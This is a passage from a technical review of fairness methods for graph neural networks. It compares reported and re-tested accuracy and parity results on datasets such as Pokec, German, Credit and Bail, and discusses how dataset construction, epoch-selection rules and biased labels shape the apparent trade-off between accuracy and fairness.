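Yang and colleagues attribute the accuracy gains to extra information about neighbours. In the simpler version, though, the correction is computed from the user's own features, so it gives the classifier no new facts about that user. It can help only by passing on patterns the MLP learned from other people's friendships.

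*FairSample* instead adds links between users from different groups who have similar features, so that everyone has some neighbours in the other group. It then uses reinforcement learning to learn which neighbours to sample for accurate and fair predictions, and adds a parity penalty to the training loss.

### Rebalancing the training data and correcting the predictions

Undersampling is much simpler than any of these methods. It discards training examples from the larger groups until the groups are balanced, so the classifier is less likely to associate region with the label. This shrinks the training set. Balancing all four combinations of region and label in the reduced Pokec-z sample would keep 5,428 of the 7,659 users. FairGB also rebalances the groups, but it changes the set of nodes during training.

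Merchant and Castillo (2023), in *Disparity, Inequality, and Accuracy Tradeoffs in Graph Neural Networks for Node Classification*, propose one method that acts before training and another that acts after it. The earlier one, PFR-AX, replaces the features X with new features X̃ that minimise

(1 − α) Σ ‖x̃ᵤ − x̃ᵥ‖² Wᵤᵥ + α Σ ‖x̃ᵤ − x̃ᵥ‖² Fᵤᵥ, with X̃ᵀX̃ = I.

The weights W link people with similar features, and F links people from different groups who rank similarly within their own group, for example by the size of the loan they request. The solution consists of the smoothest patterns on these two sets of links combined, so PFR-AX is itself a kind of low-frequency method on a redesigned graph. PFR-AX also applies this method to a numerical summary of the network, then rebuilds the links from the result, keeping each person's number of links as close to the original as possible.

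The later method, PostProcess, relabels as positive a random fraction γ of the people in the protected group whom the classifier labelled negative. It never changes a positive prediction to a negative one. In the earlier example of 200 users, relabelling a third of the 60 rejected users in the second region closes the 20-point gap. On average, 4 of these 20 users have a positive recorded label and 16 do not, so accuracy falls from 76 to 70 percent. Choosing the 20 with the highest scores, as a shifted threshold would, should reduce accuracy less if the scores are informative.

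### The accuracy that developers reported

The original papers reported small losses in accuracy or outright gains. In the table, "before" means the same network without the fairness method. Credit is a graph of credit card users with age as the sensitive attribute. GIN is another type of GNN.

| Method | Data and model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ΔSP before | ΔSP after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
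| FairGNN | Pokec-z, GCN | 70.2% | 70.0% | 9.9 | 0.9 |
| FairGNN | Pokec-n, GCN | 70.5% | 70.1% | 9.6 | 0.8 |
| FairVGNN | Credit, GIN | 74.0% | 78.2% | 14.5 | 2.9 |
| FairSIN | Pokec-z, GCN | 66.8% | 67.8% | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| FairSIN | Pokec-n, GCN | 68.6% | 69.3% | 3.8 | 0.6 |

*FairSample* reported improvements in fairness of up to 65.5 percent, with accuracy at most 5.0 percent lower.

The FairVGNN result on Credit is weaker than it looks. By Sasaki's counts, 77.9 percent of the people in Credit have a positive label, so a classifier that labelled everyone positive would be almost as accurate as FairVGNN and would have no fairness gaps between groups. In the same comparison, accuracy at the decision threshold rose, but AUC, which measures how well the model tells positive cases from negative ones, fell from 74.4 to 71.4 percent.

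FairSIN's accuracy gains on Pokec are about as large as the spread between runs. Its parity gains are clearer, but they do not all come from neutralisation. On Pokec-z, the discriminator alone lowered ΔSP to 2.0 points and neutralisation alone lowered it to 2.7, although neutralisation kept accuracy about half a point higher. Yang and colleagues call neutralisation the most important part of the design, which the accuracy results support to some extent but the Pokec-z parity results do not.

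### Sasaki's retest on Pokec

Developers usually choose the settings for both their own method and its competitors. In October 2025, Sasaki published a benchmark that ran eight methods under common conditions: an unmodified GNN, FairGNN, NIFTY, FairSIN, FairGB, undersampling, FairDrop and BIND, which removes the training nodes that contribute most to bias. Sasaki combined each method with four GNN backbones and three rules for when to stop training, then ran the 96 combinations on nine graphs, though some ran out of memory or time. Each run used 60 percent of the nodes for training and 20 percent each for validation and testing. Sasaki tuned the settings separately and averaged the results over five splits.

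These are a GCN's results on the reduced Pokec samples when training stops at the best validation accuracy. Accuracy is in percent and the gaps are in percentage points.

| Method | Pokec-z accuracy | ΔSP | ΔEO | Pokec-n accuracy | ΔSP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GCN | 68.58 | 7.11 | 9.10 | 66.53 | 7.89 | 12.89 |
| FairGNN | 68.12 | 3.00 | 4.38 | 66.61 | 4.50 | 8.45 |
| NIFTY | 68.64 | 7.13 | 8.86 | 66.79 | 9.42 | 12.66 |
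| FairSIN | 68.88 | 6.48 | 8.44 | 67.07 | 8.00 | 10.92 |
| FairGB | 57.01 | 5.33 | 6.61 | 61.71 | 10.01 | 12.16 |
| Undersampling | 65.04 | 1.75 | 3.03 | 66.63 | 3.72 | 6.47 |
| FairDrop | 68.75 | 10.58 | 11.39 | 63.90 | 7.84 | 12.11 |
| BIND | 64.06 | 11.00 | 10.71 | 66.31 | 14.81 | 19.06 |

FairGNN provides the best support for the developers' case. On Pokec-z it cut ΔSP from 7.11 to 3.00 points while lowering accuracy by about half a point, and on Pokec-n it cut ΔSP from 7.89 to 4.50 with no loss of accuracy. Sasaki reports variances, which appear to be variances of proportions multiplied by 100. If so, the unmodified GCN's accuracy on Pokec-z varied by about one point from split to split, so the half-point loss may be noise, but the fall in ΔSP is too large to be noise.

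FairSIN did not repeat its reported success. On Pokec-n, it raised accuracy by half a point but left ΔSP essentially unchanged at 8.00 points. Its original code also uses fairness to decide when to stop training, so the stopping rule may explain part of the difference from the reported results. Sasaki found that fairness methods often predicted better than the unmodified GNN but were less fair.

Undersampling did surprisingly well on Pokec-n, where it was as accurate as FairGNN and had smaller gaps, without using an adversary or an estimator. On Pokec-z it had the smallest gaps of any method but lost 3.5 points of accuracy. Its accuracy there had a standard deviation of nearly seven points, which suggests that training went badly wrong on at least one split. Since such a simple method came this close, a fairer result on Pokec probably doesn't require a sophisticated way to separate region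 from the label.

Sasaki compared methods on five measures of accuracy and fairness at once, and the unmodified GNN was never Pareto-optimal on either reduced sample, whatever the backbone or stopping rule. FairGNN and FairSIN were each Pareto-optimal five times on Pokec-n and six times on Pokec-z. Ordinary GNNs therefore leave room for improvement on these samples.

The advantage largely disappears on the full samples, where only about a tenth of users have both a recorded label and a region.

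| Method | Pokec-z accuracy | ΔSP | Pokec-n accuracy | ΔSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GCN | 90.07 | 6.32 | 89.13 | 2.59 |
| FairGNN | 87.64 | 6.73 | 84.78 | 2.89 |
| NIFTY | 90.13 | 6.43 | 88.98 | 3.84 |
| FairSIN | 89.48 | 6.21 | 87.67 | 3.14 |
| Undersampling | 87.99 | 4.41 | 87.86 | 2.77 |
| FairDrop | 89.14 | 9.80 | 85.22 | 1.61 |

FairGNN lost 2.4 points of accuracy on Pokec-z and 4.4 on Pokec-n without reducing ΔSP on either. Its accuracy also varied widely between splits, possibly because the adversarial training sometimes failed. Undersampling reduced ΔSP on Pokec-z. FairDrop reduced it on Pokec-n but increased it by more than half on Pokec-z. The unmodified GNN was Pareto-optimal eight times on the full Pokec-n sample, as often as any fairness method.

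### Different winners on different graphs

Merchant and Castillo concluded in 2023 that no intervention offers the best trade-off in every case. They tested nine versions of each GNN, including the unmodified one, on four graphs. A selection of their results shows how much the ranking of interventions changes. Each cell gives AUC and then ΔSP in points, and the PostProcess column uses the γ that gave the lowest disparity.

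| Graph and model | Unmodified | Sensitive attribute deleted | PFR-AX | NIFTY | PostProcess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, GCN | 0.687, 5.2 | 0.688, 2.9 | 0.638, 3.9 | 0.658, 2.2 | 0.670, 1.1 |
| German, GraphSAGE | 0.688, 4.5 | 0.685, 5.0 | 0.708, 2.8 | 0.653, 4.0 | 0.680, 1.0 |
| Credit, GCN | 0.720, 2.5 | 0.681, 6.2 | 0.727, 1.3 | 0.715, 3.6 | 0.713, 1.4 |
| Pokec-z, GCN | 0.701, 0.5 | 0.701, 0.4 | 0.615, 0.5 | 0.627, 0.7 | 0.700, 0.6 |
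| Pokec-z, GraphSAGE | 0.828, 0.9 | 0.830, 0.4 | 0.778, 0.3 | 0.806, 0.4 | 0.827, 1.0 |

On the German dataset, PFR-AX improved both AUC and parity when used with GraphSAGE, a GNN that can learn from samples of each node's neighbours, but reduced AUC by nearly five points when used with a GCN. Deleting the sensitive attribute from the features helped the GCN on German but harmed it on Credit. These reversals are hard to reconcile with the idea that each method has its own trade-off, which a better design would reduce on every graph.

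On Pokec-z, the unmodified models had almost no disparity to correct. A classifier that selected half of the roughly 13,500 test users at random would have an average ΔSP of about 0.7 points, and the unmodified models were already near that level. PFR-AX and NIFTY therefore lowered AUC for no clear benefit.

PostProcess can only raise the protected group's selection rate, so it increases disparity once that rate equals the other group's. On Credit, ΔSP fell and then rose again as γ increased. On Penn94, a network of Facebook users with gender as the sensitive attribute, PostProcess raised the GCN's ΔSP from 1.9 to 2.8 points. But it adds almost no computing time, whereas the PFR step took 47 minutes on Pokec-z.

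### Subgraph filtering and other recent methods

In *Fair Graph U-Net*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2025) aim to make graph pooling fairer. Pooling condenses a graph by keeping only its most important nodes, which can leave one group with few representatives. Their method keeps equal numbers of nodes from each group and spreads the resulting changes in rank over many individuals. When it reconnects the remaining nodes, it also avoids linking mostly members of the same group. On three datasets, they report better fairness than earlier methods and comparable predictive performance.

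In *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (August 2026), Lu, Tian and colleagues returned to weakening links, but only those they expected to spread bias. Their method, SF-GNN, targets a link between members of the same group if it touches a well-connected node or forms part of a triangle. During training, it drops each targeted link with probability p and otherwise multiplies its weight by γ. It also penalizes the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities, increasing the penalty gradually over the first 100 rounds of training.

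On Pokec-n, SF-GNN had the highest accuracy and the lowest ΔSP of the eleven methods tested. It reached 91.3 percent accuracy with a ΔSP of 1.1 points, compared with 84.9 percent and 1.6 points for a GCN, 85.2 percent and 1.7 points for FairGNN, and 85.3 percent and 1.6 points for FairSIN. However, its ΔEO of 3.3 points was higher than the GCN's 2.8.

The filter itself is unlikely to explain this. Lu and colleagues count a node as well connected if it has more links than roughly half of all nodes, so the filter probably targets most links within a region. With the values of p and γ they tried, a targeted link keeps between 49 and 81 percent of its weight on average. Even if the filter targeted every link within a region, the share of weight on links between regions in Pokec-n would rise from 4.3 percent to at most about 8 percent. Kose and colleagues' convex filter raised it to 44 percent.

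Lu and colleagues also tested versions of SF-GNN with one part removed or changed. The Income graph is built from census records, and the NBA graph links 403 basketball players. The sensitive attribute is race in Income and nationality in NBA. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, then ΔSP in points.

| Version | Pokec-n | Income | NBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SF-GNN | 91.3, 1.1 | 74.6, 3.4 | 72.2, 2.3 |
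| No parity penalty | 91.5, 0.6 | 76.3, 21.8 | 70.4, 6.5 |
| No link filter | 91.0, 1.4 | 73.6, 2.9 | 72.1, 9.2 |
| Same number of links filtered at random | 91.3, 1.1 | 74.4, 3.3 | 72.0, 7.4 |

On Pokec-n, filtering random links worked as well as filtering the targeted ones, and removing the parity penalty slightly improved both accuracy and parity. On Income, the penalty produced nearly all of the reduction in ΔSP. Without it, ΔSP rose to 21.8 points and accuracy rose by 1.7. Removing the filter lowered ΔSP on Income, German and Credit.

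NBA is the only graph on which targeting seems to matter much, but its test set has only about 100 players. With so few, chance alone should produce a ΔSP of around nine points, so an average of 2.3 may partly reflect a favourable split or choice of settings.

All four versions reached about 91 percent accuracy on Pokec-n, so the gain of six points over the GCN came from something they share. SF-GNN has residual connections, which carry a node's earlier representation forward, as well as normalisation layers and a larger final classifier. A GNN with the same architecture but without the fairness modifications would be the right baseline for measuring how much accuracy is lost to fairness.

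## The case that reported trade-offs reflect data and evaluation choices

Sceptics question three things that most of the results so far depend on: a few public datasets, a rule for choosing which version of a trained model to report, and the assumption that recorded labels are correct.

### Tables turned into graphs

Three of the most common test datasets began as tables. German describes 1,000 bank clients, and the task is to predict good or bad credit without depending on gender. The sensitive attribute is race in Bail, which covers 18,876 defendants, and age in Credit, which covers 30,000 card users. The tables had no links, so researchers linked similar records. Qian and colleagues argue that these links only repeat information already in the features.

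They tested this by adding an MLP, which ignores links, to the usual comparison. They also tested three real networks: the two Pokec samples and NBA, where the task is to predict whether a player earns more than the league median. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, then ΔSP in points, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | MLP | GCN | FairGNN | NIFTY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 71.36, 7.25 | 71.52, 36.67 | 69.84, 1.78 | 70.40, 4.79 |
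| Bail | 88.13, 0.76 | 84.49, 7.43 | 84.50, 7.32 | 77.68, 5.04 |
| Credit | 76.91, 2.26 | 73.58, 11.47 | 73.41, 4.41 | 73.54, 8.56 |
| Pokec-z | 65.18, 2.76 | 69.36, 4.76 | 65.97, 2.41 | 64.47, 3.51 |
| Pokec-n | 67.42, 6.57 | 70.15, 7.84 | 65.71, 5.78 | 65.57, 5.66 |
| NBA | 67.32, 4.00 | 72.02, 2.03 | 70.33, 1.85 | 62.44, 6.21 |

Bail is the clearest case, because ignoring the links there improves both accuracy and parity. The MLP, which does not use them, is 3.6 points more accurate than the GCN and has almost no parity gap. NIFTY lowers ΔSP by 2.4 points compared with the GCN, but also lowers accuracy by 6.8 points. The MLP does no better than the GCN on equal opportunity, with a ΔEO of 4.42 points against 4.31. The GCN's ΔSP is also close to the base rate gap of 7.5 points, which is the ΔSP a perfect classifier would have.

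Qian and colleagues also counted the links between each combination of group and label. The table compares these counts with those expected if links did not depend on group or label.

| Dataset | Links joining the same label | Expected | Links joining the same group | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 59% | 58% | 80% | 57% |
| Bail | 78% | 53% | 52% | 50% |
| Credit | 74% | 66% | 96% | 84% |

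In German, the links follow gender but are almost unrelated to credit risk. Averaging over neighbours therefore adds information about gender and very little about the label, which fits the GCN's ΔSP of 36.67 points at the same accuracy as the MLP. In Bail, the links follow the label, but the GCN still does worse than the MLP. Links that tend to connect nodes with the same label can add no information about that label if the features used to generate them already reveal it.

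However, the ranking on Bail may depend on the training setup. Sasaki trained a plain GCN on 60 percent of the nodes and got 91.28 percent accuracy, higher than Qian and colleagues' MLP. Sasaki did not test an MLP, which might also have improved with this setup.

### Classifiers that give everyone the same answer

As FairVGNN's results on Credit showed, always predicting the more common label can be hard to beat. In German, this would be right for 70 percent of people, while the four methods reached between 69.8 and 71.5 percent accuracy. In Credit, it would be right for 77.9 percent, which is more than any of the four achieved. Sasaki's GCN-based methods all reached between 78.0 and 78.6 percent on Credit, only 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points higher.

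On Credit, the MLP appears to have predicted the same label for everyone in four of its five runs. Its ΔSP had a mean of 2.26 points and a standard deviation of 4.51, and its ΔEO had a mean of 1.78 and a standard deviation of 3.56. Five non-negative numbers can have a standard deviation twice their mean only if four of them are zero. The reported accuracy, with a mean of 76.91 percent and a standard deviation of 1.94, is also consistent with four runs at 77.88 percent, the exact share of positive labels, and one at 73.0 percent.

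The MLP's small fairness gaps on Credit are therefore mostly what a trivial classifier would produce. The MLP seems to rank users better than the GCN, with an AUC of 71.4 percent against 67.6, but this comparison can't show that it is both useful and fair.

### Networks where the links help

On the three real networks, the GCN is more accurate than the MLP, by 4.2 points on Pokec-z, 2.7 on Pokec-n and 4.7 on NBA. Qian and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the main problem with all six datasets is that their links lack meaningful information, and that graph-based methods therefore tend to underperform an MLP. Their tables support this for Bail and, with the reservations above, for German and Credit, but not for Pokec or NBA.

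They also state that the MLP beats FairGNN and NIFTY on every measure for the three similarity graphs. But on German, both methods have a smaller ΔSP than the MLP, and FairGNN also has a smaller ΔEO.

The results better support a narrower criticism, that any claim that a fair GNN is worth using on Pokec-n should include a comparison with an MLP. FairGNN and NIFTY are each about 1.8 points less accurate than the MLP on this dataset, so they lose all the accuracy the GCN gained from the links. Their ΔSP is only slightly lower than the MLP's, by less than one point.

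Qian and colleagues then edited the similarity graphs to make the links more useful. In the German dataset, for example, they removed 4,000 links between men with different credit labels and added 2,500 links between people of the same gender and label. The GCN's accuracy rose to 82.1 percent, with a ΔSP of 24.5 points. NIFTY lowered ΔSP to 4.3 points, but its accuracy was only 74.4 percent.

This trade-off did not show up in the original German graph because its links added no accuracy that could be lost. The edited graph is artificial, since its links were chosen using the labels the model has to predict. But Sasaki also found a clearer trade-off on the knowledge graphs, whose links are real, than on Pokec or the similarity graphs. Weak datasets are a good reason to distrust particular estimates of how much accuracy is lost to fairness, but better datasets may well produce higher estimates.

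Recent papers still use the older datasets. *Learning Fair Graph Representations with Multi-view Information Bottleneck* (2025) tests a new method on German, Bail, Credit and Pokec against a GCN and seven fairness methods, but not against an MLP. *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares ten methods on seven datasets, including the same three similarity graphs, and also leaves out an MLP.

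Dong and colleagues conclude that improving fairness need not reduce utility, because some fairness methods had a higher AUC than the plain GNN. On Bail, FairGNN had an AUC of 92.9 percent, compared with 84.6 for the GNN, and a slightly smaller ΔSP. But Qian and colleagues' MLP reached 90.7 percent on Bail without any fairness method, so a weak baseline may explain much of FairGNN's gain.

Other results in the same benchmark look more like a trade-off. On Pokec-n, FairWalk, which builds representations from random walks balanced between groups, had a ΔSP of only 0.3 points, but its AUC was 61.5 percent, compared with 67.1 percent for the GNN. Dong and colleagues also tested methods for individual fairness, which requires similar people to receive similar predictions. In those tests, the plain GNN had the highest AUC on six of the seven datasets.

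### Choosing the final epoch

A neural network changes with every epoch, or round of training, so researchers have to choose which version to report. They normally choose the one that performs best on a validation set, kept separate from the training and test data. Fairness researchers use different rules for this choice, sometimes within one paper. Qian and colleagues point out that the paper introducing NIFTY used validation loss to choose which epoch to report for NIFTY, but validation AUC for FairGNN.

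They ran NIFTY on German under three existing rules, and an appendix reports another set of results that includes their own rule. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, then ΔSP in points.

| Rule for choosing the epoch | Main comparison | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Fairest epoch above preset accuracy and AUC | 69.2, 2.58 | 70.0, 1.67 |
| Lowest validation loss | 69.2, 8.16 | 71.2, 1.09 |
| Highest validation AUC | 61.6, 5.55 | 65.6, 6.86 |
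| Qian and colleagues' rule | not reported | 72.0, 1.47 |

In the main comparison, NIFTY's ΔSP ranges from 2.58 to 8.16 points depending on the rule, which is enough to change how it ranks against other methods. Validation loss gives the largest ΔSP there, at 8.16 points, but the smallest in the appendix, at 1.09. This difference is bigger than the difference between any two rules in the main comparison.

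A small test set probably explains much of this. The accuracies are all multiples of 0.4 percent, which suggests a test set of 250 people, of whom about 78 would be women. A classifier that selected 80 percent of the 250 at random would have an average ΔSP of about four percentage points. The German results show that reported gaps are unstable, but they do not isolate the effect of the rule.

The selection rule mattered less on Pokec, where FairGNN's ΔSP stayed between 0.8 and 1.3 points on Pokec-z and between 8.1 and 9.0 on Pokec-n under all four rules. On NBA, choosing the highest validation AUC produced a model that never predicted a positive label. Both gaps were therefore zero, and accuracy was 47.9 percent, but the test AUC was the highest of the four. This is possible because AUC measures how well a model ranks people, and a model can rank them well even when every score falls on the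 same side of the decision threshold.

Qian and colleagues propose one rule for every method:

1. Find the highest validation accuracy, AUC and F1 reached in any epoch. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases the model finds.
2. Keep the epochs that reach at least 95 percent of all three maximums.
3. Among these, choose the epoch with the smallest ΔSP + ΔEO.
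4. Repeat with thresholds of 94, 93, 92, 91 and 90 percent, and switch to a newly admitted epoch only if it is fairer than the current choice.

The accuracy thresholds for choosing an epoch adapt to each dataset, so nobody has to set them by hand. As printed, though, the procedure always continues down to 90 percent of the best accuracy, so the stricter thresholds can affect only ties. If the best epoch has 70 percent accuracy, the rule may choose one with 63 percent to gain a little fairness. Part of any accuracy loss measured this way may therefore come from the rule's tolerance for lower accuracy.

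The rule can also choose a classifier that gives everyone the same label, because its fairness gaps are zero. On Credit, labelling everyone positive passes the 90 percent threshold for accuracy unless some epoch exceeds 86.5 percent, and its F1 of 87.6 percent also passes. It can pass the AUC threshold too, if the underlying scores still rank people well. This probably explains why the MLP gave everyone the same label in four runs. Requiring accuracy above the share of the more common label would exclude such classifiers.

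Scores that combine accuracy and fairness have the same weakness. *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* ranks models by their distance from perfect accuracy and parity,

√((1 − accuracy)² + ΔSP²),

where lower is better. Labelling everyone positive on Credit scores 0.22, while Qian and colleagues' GCN scores 0.29 and their FairGNN 0.27.

### How much the stopping rule explains

Sasaki's benchmark gives a broader estimate of how much these choices matter. It uses Shapley values to divide the variation in results among the fairness method, the GNN backbone and the stopping rule. A factor's Shapley value is its average contribution to explaining the results, over every possible order of adding the factors.

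| Graphs | Measure | Fairness method | Backbone | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail and Credit | ΔSP | 55.1% | 6.5% | 38.4% |
| Bail and Credit | ΔEO | 12.3% | 39.2% | 48.5% |
| Pokec | ΔSP | 84.4% | 0.9% | 14.7% |
| Pokec | ΔEO | 69.1% | 1.1% | 29.7% |
| Knowledge graphs | ΔSP | 48.5% | 4.0% | 47.4% |
| Knowledge graphs | ΔEO | 48.3% | 2.3% | 49.5% |

The stopping rule accounts for 38 to 50 percent of the variation in fairness on the similarity and knowledge graphs. If a paper compares methods under different rules, an effect of the rule could easily look like an effect of the method. On Pokec, which supplies most of the evidence about spectral filters, the rule matters much less, and the choice of method matters most.

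These percentages depend on the rules Sasaki chose. Two of them maximise accuracy or F1, but the third maximises

accuracy + F1 − 0.5(ΔSP + ΔEO),

so it favours fair models directly and acts partly as a fairness method itself. Three rules that all ignored fairness might have explained less. A common stopping rule would make comparisons cleaner, but it would not remove the trade-off, because someone still has to decide how much accuracy the rule may give up.

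### Biased labels

Accuracy measures agreement with recorded labels. If an unfair process produced those labels, a classifier that corrects the unfairness will seem to make mistakes. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, argue that researchers often cite biased labels as a reason to build fair models and then treat the same labels as correct when measuring accuracy.

Suppose there are 1,000 job applicants in each of two groups, and 500 in each group are qualified. Past interviewers recognised every qualified applicant in group A but wrongly recorded 200 of the 500 in group B as unqualified. The recorded base rates are therefore 50 and 30 percent. Three classifiers could select the following people:

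| People selected | Accuracy on recorded labels | ΔSP | Accuracy on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with a positive recorded label | 100% | 20 points | 90% |
| Everyone who is qualified | 90% | 0 | 100% |
| Everyone with a positive recorded label, plus 200 unqualified people in group B | 90% | 0 | 80% |

Parity seems to reduce accuracy by 10 points, the minimum loss for two equal-sized groups whose base rates differ by 20 points. But the second classifier loses only recorded accuracy, and its true accuracy is 10 points higher than the first's. The third classifier has the same recorded accuracy and ΔSP as the second, yet its true accuracy is 10 points lower than the first's. Parity improves true accuracy only if the classifier selects the people whose labels are wrong.

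Errors in the recorded labels can also hide a gap in equal opportunity. The first classifier has a ΔEO of zero on the recorded labels, but it selects all the qualified people in group A and only 60 percent of those in group B.

Wick and colleagues tested the argument by simulation because they needed to know the true labels. They used synthetic data and COMPAS, a set of criminal justice records from a Florida county. For COMPAS, they treated the recorded labels as true, removed records until the two groups had equal base rates, and then added bias to the labels. Fairer classifiers did worse when measured on the biased labels but better when measured on the original labels, where their advantage grew with the amount of bias.

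This assumes that the groups' true base rates are equal. When Wick and colleagues kept the unequal base rates in COMPAS, fairness at first reduced performance even on the unbiased labels. It improved performance only after they added enough label bias.

They also studied selection bias, where the labels may be right but the training sample makes group and label look related. Two methods that enforced parity on the training data overcompensated and favoured the protected group. Wick and colleagues' own method did better by penalising

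(p̄₁ − p̄₂)²,

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the two groups' average predicted probabilities on a separate set of people without labels. This works only if those people are a representative sample. One of the NeurIPS reviews of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) called the assumption that the unlabelled data are fair a critical limitation. *How to be fair?* (2024) re-examines the experiments and argues that selection bias should give different results from label bias, so evidence about one kind does not automatically apply to the other.

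### Correct labels but less informative features

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, make a related argument but assume that the labels are correct. They attribute the bias to the features, which may measure ability with more noise for a disadvantaged group. Enforcing equal opportunity then lowers accuracy, as in Xian and colleagues' example where the features are more informative about one group than the other.

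Their example uses exam scores with a standard deviation of 1. In the advantaged group, unqualified people average 0 and qualified people average 4. In the disadvantaged group, the averages are 1 and 4. Half of each group is qualified, so the most accurate cutoff lies midway between the averages, at 2 for the advantaged group and 2.5 for the disadvantaged one. (Dutta and colleagues print 1.5 for the latter, but their formula gives 2.5.)

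With these cutoffs, the classifier selects 97.7 percent of qualified people in the advantaged group and 93.3 percent in the disadvantaged group. Lowering the second cutoff to 2 closes the gap but raises the share of unqualified people selected in the disadvantaged group from 6.7 to 15.9 percent. Accuracy in that group falls from 93.3 to 90.9 percent.

Dutta and colleagues prove that ideal distributions always exist on which the fair classifier is also the most accurate. In one such distribution for this example, unqualified people in the disadvantaged group would score 0 on average instead of 1. The cutoff of 2 would then be optimal, with 97.7 percent accuracy.

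The theorem shows only that such distributions exist. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that there can be many, and we cannot tell from the observed data which one, if any, describes people's real abilities. Their result also concerns equal opportunity when the labels are equally common. It does not remove the loss of accuracy that statistical parity causes where true base rates differ.

Their more practical proposal is to collect better information, because the gain can be measured without guessing at an ideal dataset. In the example, they add a second test on which unqualified people in the disadvantaged group average 1 and qualified people average 2. The most accurate classifier for that group now reaches 94.3 percent accuracy, and the fair one reaches 92.7 percent. Equal opportunity therefore lowers accuracy by 1.6 points instead of 2.4, and the fair classifier is more accurate than it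 was without the second test.

### The shortage of unbiased labels

Testing for label bias requires a second, more trustworthy set of labels, which few datasets have. *ABCFair* (2024) uses a school performance dataset that has both. Methods trained on the biased labels showed the usual trade-off when tested on biased labels, but when they were tested on the unbiased labels, accuracy rose with fairness. The methods with the best conventional trade-off did worse on the unbiased labels. This is stronger evidence than a simulation, although it comes from a single dataset that is not a network.

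*Navigating Towards Fairness with Data Selection* (2024) presents a method meant to work without a clean set of labels. It uses a model not trained on the task to help select the examples least affected by bias. The method improved accuracy in the paper's experiments, but the model may have biases of its own that affect the selection, so the paper adds a mechanism to limit them.

In graph datasets, label bias is more plausible for some labels than for others. A hiring decision can easily reflect prejudice, but the sport a professional athlete plays is not in doubt, so label bias cannot explain the large loss of accuracy under parity on the Sport network. On Pokec, the minimum loss is only about one point, so biased labels can explain little.

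Where no better labels exist, researchers can still estimate how many labels would have to be wrong for the argument to hold. In the Credit dataset, 78.4 percent of the larger age group and 72.8 percent of the smaller one have a positive label. If the true rates were equal and the only errors were false negatives in the smaller group, about 150 of that group's 730 negative labels would have to be wrong. The label records whether a person defaulted on a payment, so an error rate of one in five would be surprising.

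## Does the graph add disparity or only pass it on?

On five of the six older datasets that Qian and colleagues tested, a GCN has a larger ΔSP than an MLP trained on the same people. Averaging over neighbours may have given the sensitive attribute more weight than it had in the features. Or the GCN may predict the recorded labels better, and those labels differ between groups. If averaging adds the disparity, changing the graph can remove it while keeping the information the links carry about the label. If the disparity comes from the labels, a classifier can remove it only by getting some labels wrong.

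### How averaging changes the weight of region

Suppose a feature mixes region and label, x = as + by, and both signals are eigenvectors of the Laplacian. One round of neighbour averaging multiplies the region part by μ_s = 1 − λ_s and the label part by μ_y = 1 − λ_y. After k rounds, the weight of region relative to the label has changed by the factor

(μ_s / μ_y)^k.

In the four-block network where region and label have separate frequencies, μ_s is 0.625 and μ_y is 0.25. Each round multiplies the weight of region relative to label by 2.5, so two rounds multiply it by 6.25. With self-links, as in a GCN, two rounds multiply it by 4.84.

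The feature x = s + 2y shows what this can do to predictions.

| Region and label | Value before averaging | Value after one round |
|---|---|---|
| s = 1, y = 1 | 3 | 1.125 |
| s = 1, y = −1 | −1 | 0.125 |
| s = −1, y = 1 | 1 | −0.125 |
| s = −1, y = −1 | −3 | −1.125 |

Before averaging, a classifier that selects everyone above zero is always right and selects half of each region. After one round of averaging, it selects everyone in one region and nobody in the other, and its accuracy falls to 50 percent.

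Averaging has the opposite effect when label homophily is stronger. Suppose each user has five friends who share only the label and two who share only the region, instead of the reverse. The two factors then swap, and two rounds of averaging reduce the weight of region relative to the label to 0.16 of its original value. The sign of a feature such as 2s + y matches the region before averaging and the label after one round. Accuracy rises from 50 to 100 percent and ΔSP falls from 100 points to zero, so averaging improves both accuracy and fairness.

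Real signals are spread over many frequencies, so one round multiplies a signal by an average factor of one minus its mean frequency. In the full Pokec-n sample, this factor is about 0.9 for region and 0.5 for the label, so one round increases the strength of region relative to the label by a factor of about 1.8.

However, the ratio describes only one feature, and classifiers use many. If a second feature mixes region and label in different proportions, the classifier can learn weights that cancel out region, whatever the first feature's ratio.

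### When averaging makes groups easier to tell apart

Averaging also cancels noise, which the ratio ignores. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *FMP*, use this to correct the common belief that averaging always strengthens group bias. In their model, links form at random, with separate probabilities within and between groups, and each group's features scatter around its own mean with the same spread. Their measure of bias is an upper bound on how much the features reveal about group membership. They prove that one round of averaging raises it if

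(share of the gap between group means that survives)² × neighbourhood size > 1,

where the neighbourhood includes the node itself. Averaging over d independent values divides their variance by d, so a group difference can stand out more clearly even though it has shrunk.

In the four-block network, each neighbourhood has 17 members. The left side is 7.1 for region and 1.5 for the label, so averaging makes both clearer, but region much more so. On Pokec-n, if every user had the average of 16.5 friends, the left side would be about 14 for region and 5 for the label. If friendships ignored region altogether, only the user's own features would preserve the gap between the means. The left side would then be about 1/17, and averaging would make region less clear. With two equal groups and neighbourhoods of 17, averaging breaks even when about 62 percent of a user's neighbourhood belongs to the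 user's own group.

By this standard, averaging on Pokec makes region much easier to detect from the features. But the classifier may not use that information, so the condition does not guarantee that predictions will differ by region.

### Two synthetic networks

Qian and colleagues built two networks, Syn-1 and Syn-2, to isolate the effect of links on predictions. Each has 5,000 nodes and 48 features, half of them noisy versions of the label and half noisy versions of the group. Syn-1 has almost equal numbers of nodes in the four combinations of group and label, so positive labels are about equally common in both groups. Only the link probabilities differ between combinations. In Syn-2, 56 percent of group 0 and 44 percent of group 1 have a positive label.

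Each cell gives accuracy in percent, then ΔSP in points.

| Network | Base rate gap | MLP | GCN | FairGNN | NIFTY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
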